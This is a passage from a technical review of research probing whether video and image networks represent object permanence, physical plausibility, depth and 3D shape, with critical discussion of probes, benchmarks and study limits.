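To test more natural footage, Xie and Alanwar added a coin to the open palm in first-person videos of people using their hands. Here the encoder itself lost most of the information about the coin when the hand closed. A probe detected the coin with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59% after it closed, where guessing gives 50%. A closed hand changes shape and hides its contents more irregularly than a rigid box, but the study doesn't establish which difference matters.

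Training only the predictor on such clips taught it a shortcut. It inferred a coin in the reopened hand in 75% of the clips where the coin was still there, but also in 100% of the clips where someone had removed it before the hand closed. The researchers then trained the encoder too and added examples of removed coins. The new network inferred a coin in all eight held-out clips where there was one, and in none where the coin had been removed or had never been there. It also did well on four clips of two people who were not in its training data. These samples are tiny, and only five of the twelve clips had a version with the coin removed. On hands from magic videos, the network still inferred a coin in about 40% of clips where it had been removed, compared with 56% where it was present.

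The study began with films of magic tricks, which show events that people find impossible. V-JEPA 2's prediction error rose and fell with the amount of motion and did not distinguish the moments that viewers had rated as surprising. This is weaker evidence about object permanence than the coin test, because few of the rated moments occurred near the time a hand reopened.

### What training adds, and what IntPhys rewards

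Further training changed V-JEPA 2's failures, so they don't follow from predicting representations alone. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L for another 16,000 steps on natural video, hiding the same block in every frame, as in its original training. The model then kept a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still usually lost a stationary one. When they mixed in masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, along with some container scenes, it kept the stationary ball to the end of the clip but tended to place a moving ball where it had last been visible. The researchers haven't identified which part of their training recipe made the difference.

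Learning about containers took much less training. The predictor trained for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes, with the encoder frozen, to infer what was inside a box after it opened. For ViT-H, the share of scenes in which the predictor inferred the hidden ball rose from at most 17% to 100%, with both controls at 2% or less. The model's IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%.

To test whether the network did better on IntPhys because it had learned permanence, Xie and Alanwar repeated the training with the same kind of scenes but never hid the inside of the opened box. They also made a version in which nothing moved, and another in which every object jumped to a random position in each frame. The table compares the resulting ViT-H networks, with all figures in per cent.

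| Extra training | IntPhys | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 3 | at most 17 |
| Inferring the contents of boxes | 93.3 | – | 100 |
| Same scenes, contents never hidden by the mask | 94.3 | 88 | at most 30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 18 | at most 30 |
| Objects jump in every frame | 88.7 | 58 | at most 30 |

A change in the IntPhys score is poor evidence that a network's object permanence has changed. Training without the container task raised the score as much as training with it, though the network still lost track of the ball in the box. The network trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well but soon lost track of a moving ball. Training on scenes in which objects never followed a continuous path added 4.5 points, presumably because it adapted the network to computer-generated pictures. The training that worked for coins in hands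 lowered the IntPhys score to 27% and 31% in two runs, well below chance.

How far this applies to the published IntPhys results is less certain. Xie and Alanwar didn't test the original V-JEPA, which had scored 98%. They mostly used a fixed context of two frames, and the ranking of their networks changed when they tried Garrido and colleagues' method of taking the lowest surprise across context lengths. With their version of that method, the ViT-H that hadn't been trained on boxes scored only 70%, well below published scores for V-JEPA models. The change in ranking may therefore come from how they implemented the method.

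The belief probe has a similar weakness when researchers use it to judge training. The network trained on jumping objects kept a stationary hidden ball in 88 to 100% of scenes, although no object in its training had stayed in place, so familiarity with the drawing style or a tendency to copy can evidently produce a high percentage. The same doubt applies to the 100% for balls in boxes, because the same program drew the training scenes and the test. With natural video as the background, the figure was still 85 to 97%, which makes pure memorisation of the backgrounds unlikely. Xie and Alanwar describe what the network learned as a prior, a standing tendency to infer a ball. They did not measure whether this training made the network worse at other tasks.

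They also state the limits of the main finding. All the belief curves for V-JEPA 2 come from one family of models and one drawing program, with simple shapes and a single speed. They did not run the two-world test on real footage of objects passing behind others. They also did not run it on a model with built-in memory, which would show how high a score the probe can give. One candidate is the type of model in *iSEE* (2026), which reserves a separate set of numbers, called a slot, for each object. *iSEE* tests whether the predicted position matches the hidden object's true position, and whether the same slot picks up the object when it returns.

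### Teaching permanence to video generators

Video generators allow a more visible test, because their output shows whether the ball comes out of the tunnel. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built WROP, a set of such tests made by 150 small programs that produce animated scenes, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity. Each program made 10,000 training samples, with varied colours, lighting and arrangements, and two test questions, for a total of 1.5 million samples and 300 questions. A model receives the first half of a clip and a written description, and has to generate the second half, in which the important event takes place.

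The researchers trained an existing 16-billion-parameter model, Cosmos3-Nano, on these samples and compared the result, PWM-WROP, with 13 other systems. Twenty people watched pairs of generated clips without knowing which models had made them and chose the better one. The researchers converted the 361 judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. PWM-WROP came third with 1,680 points, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which each had 1,724, but the gap is well within the margin of error. Among models that continue a clip directly from its last frame, PWM-WROP came first. The next best, Grok Imagine, had 1,457 points, which implies that PWM-WROP would win about 78% of comparisons between the two.

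Some failures plainly violate object permanence. When three balls rolled into parallel tunnels, Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball at the exit. In another scene, a ball lies under the front cup of three on a turntable, which then rotates 180 degrees. PWM-WROP lifted the correct cup, but Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly and then revealed the ball under the cup that was now at the front. It left the ball at its old location instead of moving it with its cup, much as Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 failed to keep a ball in a moving box.

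The ranking is less informative about permanence than these examples are. Raters judged each clip on permanence, fit to the description and how natural its motion looked. Seven of the systems are editing tools that repaint the input frame by frame, so they can't show what happens afterwards, and their mostly middling or low ratings may reflect that. The two top-ranked systems can regenerate the whole scene from the description.

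The evidence that training caused PWM-WROP's success is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in architecture, and they did not include Cosmos3-Nano without the extra training in the human comparison. The test questions came from the same 150 programs as the training data, so we don't know whether PWM-WROP would do as well with a new kind of scene. Within the test, it ranked first when a screen passed in front of stationary objects, third for containers, and only eighth for collisions, although the ratings for individual types of scene are based on few judgments.

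### Events that continue out of view

Objects can also change while they are hidden. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests video generators on processes such as pouring water or melting ice, interrupting the view with an obstacle, darkness or a turn of the camera. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of camera turns, with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

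A model's memory of a hidden object can be tested only if its video shows the object leaving view and returning. Many models kept the object in view or never brought it back, and only 2,073 videos contained an object that clearly left and returned. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, produced a usable return in 73% of its videos, while Kling v2.6, which receives only a written request for the camera movement, did so in 3%. Lu and colleagues therefore scored how often objects returned separately from whether the returned objects were correct. For the second measure, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about each returned object, and its probabilities for the correct answers gave a score from 0 to 1. Models that often brought the object back typically scored about 0.6 to 0.66 for its state, meaning its pose or the outcome of the event.

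Models had more trouble with objects that changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than with objects that moved elsewhere. Gen3C scored 0.56 on the first kind and 0.71 on the second. A stored record of the scene helps a model redraw what was there before, but it contains nothing about changes that happened out of view. Larger models did no better on state. When Wan-Fun 2.1 grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of usable returns rose from 13.8% to 18.2%, but the state score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The drop is small and the two scores cover different sets of videos, so this doesn't show that size does harm.

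Lu and colleagues conclude that models typically resume an event where they left it instead of advancing it while it is out of view. Their examples support this more strongly than their scores do. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher after the object returned to view than while it was in view. The two scores come from different videos, so comparing them directly is risky, but many of these models evidently depict events poorly even when the camera never turns away. A low score after the object returns may therefore reflect this general weakness, with no additional loss while the object was hidden.

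The scoring method is also open to dispute. The automatic state scores contradicted human preferences on only eight of 136 pairs of returned objects, which suggests that obvious errors are rare. But *World Observer* (2026) objects that a VLM judges whether a return looks natural and can't verify where the object went while it was out of view. This matters most in busy scenes, where several outcomes would look plausible.

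In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) attributes part of the failure to the software that runs the models. This software usually discards a model's working memory after each request, on the assumption that it can be recomputed. According to Lin, some of a video model's state can't be recomputed, so the model may lose a scene it had represented correctly. The argument is strongest for simulators that a planner calls many times, returning to earlier scenes. It would not explain an error within a clip that a model generates in a single request with its working memory intact.

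## Where physical plausibility is represented inside video networks

Xie and Alanwar found that V-JEPA 2 contained information about a hidden ball that its predictor barely used. A network may likewise contain enough information to separate possible events from impossible ones even if its predictions, or the videos it generates, are poor. Researchers look for such information by probing each stage of the computation. Most current video networks are *transformers*, which pass the patches of a video through a stack of layers, each revising the representations from the layer before.

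### A jump one third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a linear probe on every layer to classify IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Each probe received the average of a video's patch representations. Probes on the early layers were around 50% accurate, little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95%. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, and also for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity separately. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one.

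Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and then declined. The researchers suggest that the last layers serve the training task of predicting representations, which doesn't necessarily preserve information about individual objects.

Many things become easier to decode deeper in a network, so the researchers also probed for tasks unrelated to physics. They found no comparable jump for recognising objects in photographs, counting objects in videos or naming actions, but they did find one for detecting shuffled video frames. The transition therefore seems specific to tasks that depend on how a scene develops over time.

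To study motion, the researchers simulated 392 short videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, using eight directions and seven speeds. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the transition onwards. Before it, direction information was scattered across patches, and a probe trained on one half of the picture failed on the other. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, direction became readable from individual patches, and probes trained on one half began to work on the other half.

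### Physics engine or separate shortcuts

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people judge physical events. Some think the mind works like a video game's physics engine, which keeps a short record of each object, such as its position and velocity, updates the record by general rules and consults it for every question. Others think people use separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 is closer to the second account, with information spread over many numbers and organised by task.

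Their main argument concerns where the network stores the ball's direction of motion and where it stores plausibility. They trained a probe, removed the part of the representation it used, and repeated this on the remainder until the probes failed. Together, the removed parts make up the *subspace* that carries the information. The 24-layer model's representations have 1,024 dimensions. From the transition through most of the later layers, direction occupied 66 to 136 of them and plausibility occupied 7 to 15.

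Only 7 to 13% of the plausibility subspace lay within the direction subspace, about the same share that a random subspace of 66 to 136 dimensions would contain (66/1,024 is 6% and 136/1,024 is 13%). The average angle between the two subspaces was 69 to 75 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. One might expect more overlap if the network used the same representation for both tasks.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction to determine plausibility, but storing the two separately doesn't establish this. A game engine also stores an object's velocity separately from whether it has collided with another object, even though it uses velocity to compute collisions. A more direct test would change the direction stored in the network and measure whether its plausibility output changes too.

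The researchers intervened on *attention*, the operation by which a transformer moves information between patches. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every patch a weighted mixture of information from the others. At the transition, some heads begin to draw mainly on patches nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers and measured what probes could still decode. The table gives the percentage correct for plausibility and object recognition, and R² for direction. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

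| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Object recognition changed little, so the intervention did not impair the network across the board. Joseph and colleagues infer that direction and plausibility depend on the same attention heads. The table also supports their claim that the two are separate, arguably better than the angles do. Blocking attention in time reduced plausibility accuracy almost to chance but left direction fairly readable, while the combined block nearly erased direction and left some information about plausibility. However, three steps is a large part of an eight-step clip, so this version of the test removed much more than local processing.

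Direction was also hard to control. Editing the representation along a single probe's axes hardly changed the direction that probes read from it. After edits along the axes of 20 probes together, a new probe trained on other videos read the intended direction with an average error of 11.9 degrees, down from 82.9. A compact record of velocity should be easier to edit. The experiment measured a probe's reading, not V-JEPA 2's predictions, so it doesn't show that the network uses the direction it stores.

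The researchers have weaker evidence for their claim that the network does not work out velocity before acceleration. They found that acceleration was readable as early as velocity, but every ball in the acceleration videos started from rest. Each ball's average speed was therefore proportional to its acceleration, so a probe that read only speed would have passed.

The study gives good reasons to doubt that V-JEPA 2's encoder keeps a compact record of each object's motion. The evidence that the network judges plausibility by rules of thumb is weaker, because nobody has identified those rules. The study also does not establish how the predictor works.

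### Running a video generator backwards

V-JEPA 2 learns by prediction, so one might expect it to pick up regularities in how objects move. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for the same information in *diffusion models*, the most common type of video generator. In training, a separate encoder compresses a real video into a shorter code. The training program mixes this code with random noise, and the network learns to estimate how the mixture should change to become clean. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and repeats a small update:

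next code = current code + step size × estimated change

A decoder then turns the final code into pictures.

This process produces internal states only for videos that the model generates. To obtain them for an existing video, Esmati and colleagues compressed the video and ran the updates in reverse, subtracting the estimated change at each step until they reached noise. The reversal is approximate. Suppose one number in the compressed video is 0.2, the network estimates a change of 3, and the step size is 0.01. The forward step gives 0.23. In reverse, the network estimates the change at 0.23 instead of 0.2 and might get 2.98, so the reverse step gives 0.2002. The errors shrink as the steps get smaller.

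The researchers used 100 steps and trained linear probes on each layer, or *block*, to classify single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on the generator WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27% halfway between video and noise, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also outperformed every V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoder tested. A linear probe on the compressed code, before the transformer processed it, scored 50%.

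These figures are averages over all blocks, which lowers a network's score if plausibility becomes readable only in later blocks. If a 24-block network scored 50% in its first eight blocks and 82% in the other sixteen, its average would be only 71%. Part of WAN-1.3B's lead may therefore come from plausibility becoming readable earlier in the network. The lead also disappeared on IntPhys 2, where all the models scored between roughly 55 and 68%.

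Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer itself constructs the plausibility signal, because the compressed code contains none. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this. The reversed process starts from the code and adds nothing random, so no block can contain more information about plausibility than the code and the text prompt together. The code may contain the signal in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Ghorbani calculated how much each part of a Wan 2.1 code changes from one frame to the next, and a linear readout of these values identified the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

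Judging pairs is easier than judging single videos, so the 78% isn't directly comparable with WAN-1.3B's 81%. The 78% does show that "absent from the input" was too strong, and it suggests that many impossible events in IntPhys can be detected from the amount of change alone, which a program can measure without any knowledge of objects.

In the generators, as in V-JEPA 2, plausibility was easiest to read from the middle or later layers. The best was block 22 of 30 in WAN-1.3B, block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX-2B and block 17 of 28 in LTX-2B. To find out which blocks affect the videos, Esmati and colleagues added noise to the output of one block at a time while the models generated videos. They then ran each new video backwards and measured how far the probe's plausibility score fell.

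The blocks most sensitive to damage were often not the ones from which physical plausibility was easiest to read. In WAN-1.3B, damage to blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX-2B was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, while LTX-2B was sensitive in both early and late blocks. Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure in early blocks and make it easiest to read in later ones. But early damage passes through every later block and may distort the video in many ways, and the probe used to score the results could have rated a generally distorted video as less physical.

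The recovered states can be wrong even when the reconstruction is convincing. With 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy on WAN-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%.

### Why probes and surprise disagree

These results appear to conflict with Garrido and colleagues' surprise test, in which VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor, did little better than untrained networks. Diffusion models are also trained to produce images, yet probes can decode plausibility from them.

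Differences between the two measurements explain most of the conflict. A network's surprise is its total error across everything it predicts, and it isn't trained to pick out impossible events, so errors from shadows, textures and small background movements can mask the error from a missing ball. A probe learns from videos already labelled as possible or impossible, so it can give weight to the few numbers that separate the two groups and ignore the rest.

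VideoMAEv2 does poorly on surprise tests, yet a probe on its largest version can separate possible from impossible videos. A network may therefore contain the information even if its surprise score is low. A high probe score doesn't show that the network's predictions favor possible events, since the probe may have learned the distinction from its labelled examples.

### How the choice of probe changes the ranking

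*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of probe on the same frozen networks. A linear probe and a multilayer probe, whose extra layers can combine numbers in more complicated ways, both received the average over all patches. A temporal attention probe received the patches separately and could compare different moments in the video.

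The researchers used IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a collection of paired videos that are very similar but have opposite answers. From MVP, they kept the 4,943 pairs that ask whether an event is plausible, nearly all originally from InfLevel and GRASP. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible videos received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this in one scene out of six (17%). On MVP, the probe had to classify both videos in a pair correctly, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs correct for five of the networks, using the best layer for each probe.

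| | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, multilayer | IntPhys 2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, multilayer | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

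The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of models. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE is last with the linear probe and first with the attention probe. On MVP, LTX-Video is first with the linear probe and last with the attention probe. A claim that one kind of training teaches a network more physics than another therefore needs to hold across several probes. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes when they ranked generators above encoders.

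The IntPhys 2 figures are also imprecise because the test set had only 51 scenes. V-JEPA 2's score with the attention probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs, so its lead over V-JEPA could be due to chance.

Punzo and colleagues checked what the probes relied on by changing the videos. On MVP, the attention probe for V-JEPA fell from 95% to about 11% when they repeated a single frame for the whole clip, so it needed more than one view of the scene. When they put the frames in random order, the probe still scored 72%, so much of what it had learned evidently didn't depend on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, shuffling made no difference to the linear and attention probes for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the network.

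The researchers also retrained the attention probe with random labels as a control, and its score fell to between 8 and 20% on the two benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than they suggest that the high scores don't come from the probe's capacity alone, because even a powerful probe couldn't predict random labels for videos it wasn't trained on. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoided this problem because its random labels carried over from training to testing. For video, applying the attention probe to an untrained network would be a better control.

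### What generators contain and what they produce

Esmati and colleagues claim in their subtitle that diffusion models "know more than they show". Their evidence about what the models show comes from earlier evaluations of generated videos, including *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* by Kang and colleagues (2025). According to their summary of that paper, making diffusion models larger did not enable them to extend basic mechanics beyond the range of their training data. The models instead imitated the nearest training example. For example, such a model might slow an unusually fast ball to a speed common in its training videos.

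Videos can also look convincing while their physics is wrong. Motamed and colleagues (2025) tested this with Physics-IQ, a benchmark for generated video. Joseph and colleagues cite the study as finding that visual realism is only weakly related to physical correctness.

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests object permanence, among other abilities. A model receives the opening frames of a video and generates the rest. A program called SAM2 then outlines each object in the generated frames, and the researchers compare these outlines with those in the true continuation. The score is the area that the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a square object is half its width away from where it should be, the outlines share half the square's area and cover 1.5 times its area, so the score is 0.33.

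Five kinds of simulated scene, such as objects passing behind columns, test object permanence, with 25 videos of each kind. The table gives average scores for versions of Cosmos.

| | Columns | Walls | Raised block | Block and object | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 diffusion, 33 frames | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-1 diffusion, 121 frames | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
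| Cosmos-2, 14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

On real footage, the five Cosmos models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested scored between 0.31 and 0.37 for permanence. These scores are low, but they measure overlap, not how often an object ceased to exist. A ball that emerges from behind a wall slightly late can lose as much overlap as one that never emerges, and the first two rows of the table suggest that errors in position accumulate in longer videos. Fifty people also rated the motion in the generated videos, and their ratings agreed well with the overlap scores (a correlation of 0.85). This supports using the score to measure motion in general, but not permanence in particular.

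WorldBench also measures physical constants. In simulated free fall, where objects should accelerate at 9.81 m/s², the average acceleration was 1.2 m/s² for Wan 2.2, 0.6 for LTX-2.0 and −0.2 for CogVideoX, so some of CogVideoX's objects accelerated upwards. Esmati and colleagues probed models from the same families, and their probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99) and its starting velocity nearly as well (0.88 to 0.99).

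The two tasks are very different, so these results don't establish that the generators contain the right physics but fail to use it. Esmati and colleagues' models processed a complete video of the throw. The three models in WorldBench received a single image, which doesn't show how an object is moving. Cosmos-2.5, which received several frames, averaged 10.5 m/s² in the simulated drops, but its individual results varied widely and it averaged only 4.8 m/s² on real footage.

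A fairer test would compare a model's internal states with its own output at the same moment. Ghorbani did this with diffusion models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure. These models output joint positions, so a program can calculate the figure's balance or rate of fall directly. At every step, the model also estimates the finished movement from its internal states.

Ghorbani found that the best layer of a model called MDM added nothing to predictions of the final movement's balance made from the model's current estimate. One fifth of the way through generation, flexible readouts tuned with equal care predicted balance with an R² of 0.89 from the estimate, 0.86 from the layer, and 0.89 from the two together. Simpler methods had made the layer seem to contain physical information that the estimate lacked. A linear probe reached 0.84 on the layer but only 0.72 on the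 estimate, and calculating balance directly from the estimate gave 0.78.

One exception was how fast jumping figures fall. Early in generation, using MDM's layers raised the R² of that prediction by about 0.08, but the gain shrank as the model's own estimate improved. Ghorbani wanted to find hidden physical information and use it to stop faulty movements early. The most common fault, a figure floating above the ground, was usually already visible in the model's early estimate. Human figures are a special case, so video generators may still contain physical information that their output lacks. Showing this would require comparing each layer with an equally flexible readout of the generator's own estimate, which Esmati and colleagues did not do.

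## Depth and solid shape in networks trained on flat images

Video gives a network some evidence about depth, because objects pass in front of each other and near things shift more than far ones when the camera moves. A photograph offers less evidence, though it contains cues such as overlap, shading and converging lines. Networks that learn to label or generate photographs are not trained to estimate distance, but researchers have still found information about depth in them. They have had less success finding abilities that people combine with depth perception, such as recognising an object from a new side or working out what someone across the room can see.

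### Decoding depth from image models

In an early study, *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict the depth in a picture from a diffusion model's internal representations as it generated the picture. The probes succeeded, although the model had learned from flat pictures without any depth measurements. The researchers then changed the representations partway through generation so that a probe would predict a different layout. The finished pictures changed too, which is evidence that the model uses this information when it generates a scene.

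El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared image networks trained on different tasks. They froze each network and trained a probe on representations from several of its layers to estimate the distance at every pixel. For indoor photographs, the probe assigned probabilities to 256 distance bins between 0 and 10 m and used the weighted average as its estimate. One score was the share of pixels where the estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, which for a wall 4 m away meant between 3.2 and 5 m. A second probe estimated which way each surface faced.

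DINOv2, a network that learns from photographs without labels, did best on both tasks. Its depth maps showed details as fine as a cow's ear. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came close behind. The probes recovered much less from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The depth maps from CLIP and from MAE, which fills in missing patches of pictures, were blurry. Those two networks seemed to give the probes little more than rules of thumb such as "floor pixels are close".

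These probes were nonlinear. El Banani and colleagues argue that a network need not store depth in a form that a weighted sum can read, or all in one layer. A more flexible probe can learn more of the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed for language. But the same kind of probe produced sharp depth maps from DINOv2 and blurry ones from CLIP, so the difference must come largely from the networks.

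### Matching a surface from another side

A network that represents a solid object should also recognise a point on its surface when the camera moves. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training a probe. They gave a network two photographs of the same object or room, and for each location in one picture they searched the other for the location with the most similar representation. To discard ambiguous matches, they calculated

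r = 1 − (distance to the best match / distance to the second-best match)

and kept the 1,000 matches with the highest values. If the two distances are 0.1 and 0.4, r is 0.75 and the match stands out. If they are 0.38 and 0.40, r is only 0.05, as might happen with two identical chair legs.

Most networks matched points well when the two viewpoints were close together but did much worse as the angle between them grew. Stable Diffusion and SAM, a network that learns to outline objects, were among the best at the smallest angles but the worst at the largest. DINOv2's performance dropped less on objects, but no network did well on rooms photographed from very different positions.

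Stable Diffusion's mistakes with chairs suggest a reason. When the viewpoint changed a lot, it confused one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. Its representations seemed to combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, as in "chair leg, on the right", which fails when the camera moves to the other side of the chair. El Banani and colleagues suspect that the same weakness explains why systems that use image generators to build 3D models of animals sometimes give them two faces.

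Scores for depth and surface direction were strongly correlated across networks (above 0.82), but they were less closely related to scores for matching across large changes of viewpoint. A good depth score therefore doesn't show that a network represents a solid object. The network may correctly estimate the distance to each visible patch of a chair and still fail to represent its front and back as parts of the same object.

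### What can be seen from somewhere else

People can also judge what is visible from a position they don't occupy. Psychologists call this visual perspective taking, and Piaget studied how it develops in children. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it in 327 networks, including image classifiers, Stable Diffusion and several VLMs. They reconstructed real scenes from video and added a green camera and a red ball to each. One task was to say which of the two was closer. The other was to say whether anything blocked the camera's view of the ball.

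Both tasks used the same 94 test pictures, so a difference in scores could not come from some pictures being harder to make out. For most networks, the researchers trained linear probes on the second-to-last layer, using up to 7,480 pictures of other scenes. The VLMs received the same instructions and 20 worked examples as the human participants.

People were right about depth order 74.7% of the time and about the green camera's view 86.8% of the time. The networks were better at depth order, where 15 of them scored within the margin of error of the human average and three scored higher than people. On the camera's view, the best network reached only 53.8%, where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-4 and Gemini both scored 52% and Claude 3 scored 50%, though these VLMs are now several generations old.

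Networks that were better at classifying photographs also tended to be better at judging depth order (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was weaker for judging the camera's view (0.34). Linsley and colleagues suggest that networks pick up depth cues while learning to recognise objects, perhaps because these cues help to separate an object from its background.

The failure of the linear probes is not conclusive by itself. Whether the camera can see the ball depends on how the positions of three things combine, and a weighted sum may be unable to combine them even if the network represents all three. The researchers therefore also *fine-tuned* the 317 image networks in their main collection, training them further on the task and letting all the weights change. After fine-tuning, 97% of the networks outperformed people on depth order, and four reached human accuracy on the camera's view.

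Fine-tuning might have taught those four to follow the line of sight, or it might have taught them a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answers on the training pictures for some other reason. For example, if the camera usually has a clear view of the ball in pictures where the two appear close together, a network could score well by measuring the gap between them, without checking whether anything blocks the view.

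To separate these possibilities, the researchers made 100 new pictures. They kept the viewpoint and a central object fixed and moved the green camera and the ball step by step from one side to the other, so that the object blocked the line between them for part of the way. An observer that follows the line of sight should change its answer when the object starts to block the line and again when it stops. One that relies on the camera and ball's apparent size or position in the picture should make mistakes, because those cues no longer indicate the answer.

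People scored 87% on the new pictures, and the best fine-tuned network scored 66%. The paper's abstract describes the networks as falling back to chance. That is too strong for the best network, although its score is inflated because it was selected as the highest of many on so few pictures. The human score is also uncertain because only three people took this test.

Linsley and colleagues also estimated which pixels most influenced each network's answers. The fine-tuned networks had learned to find the camera and the ball, so their failure was not due to overlooking these objects. The researchers infer that the networks relied on size and location, but acknowledge that they could not determine exactly how. The evidence that the networks did not follow the line of sight is therefore stronger than the evidence for what they did instead. The experiment also shows that a network with human-level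 accuracy on new scenes may still be using a shortcut if those scenes come from the same process as the training pictures.

### Learning from several views of one scene

The networks in these experiments mostly learned from unrelated pictures, so little in their training linked the front of a chair to its back. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) studied networks that learn from several photographs of the same scene. Their main example, VGGT, is a general-purpose transformer with no built-in rules of geometry. It learns to predict the distance at each pixel and the position of each camera.

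Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the observer had to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were computer-generated shapes with no name, which an observer can't match by recognising what they are. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

VGGT has no output for choosing a picture, so the researchers used one that it already had. Alongside each distance, VGGT gives a confidence value. In simplified form, training reduces

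loss = c × e − α log c

at each pixel, where e is the error in the estimated distance, c is the confidence and α is a fixed number. High confidence makes errors more costly, while the second term rewards confidence. The loss is lowest when c = α / e, so the network does best to be confident where it expects small errors. With α at 0.2, the ideal confidence is 2 for an error of 0.1 and only 0.5 for an error of 0.4.

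Two views of the same object help VGGT estimate distance because it can find the same points in both, which it can't do with views of different objects. The researchers gave the network every pair of pictures and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out. They did not train the network on the task or fit a probe to its representations.

Bonnen and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0% and perfect performance gives 100%. VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). For trials with three pictures, the human score corresponds to about 86% correct before rescaling. DINOv2, which VGGT uses as its first stage, scored 28.5%.

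The difference in training probably doesn't explain all of that gap. DINOv2 processed each picture separately, and the researchers chose the picture whose representation was least similar to the others. VGGT processed the pictures in pairs and produced a confidence value. None of the three other multi-view networks tested (DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3) reached human accuracy, so training on several views was not sufficient by itself.

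People also tended to be less accurate on trials where VGGT was less confident. The researchers sorted trials into 30 groups by how much more confident VGGT was about the matching pair than about the other pairs. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest gap and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between this gap and human accuracy was 0.83.

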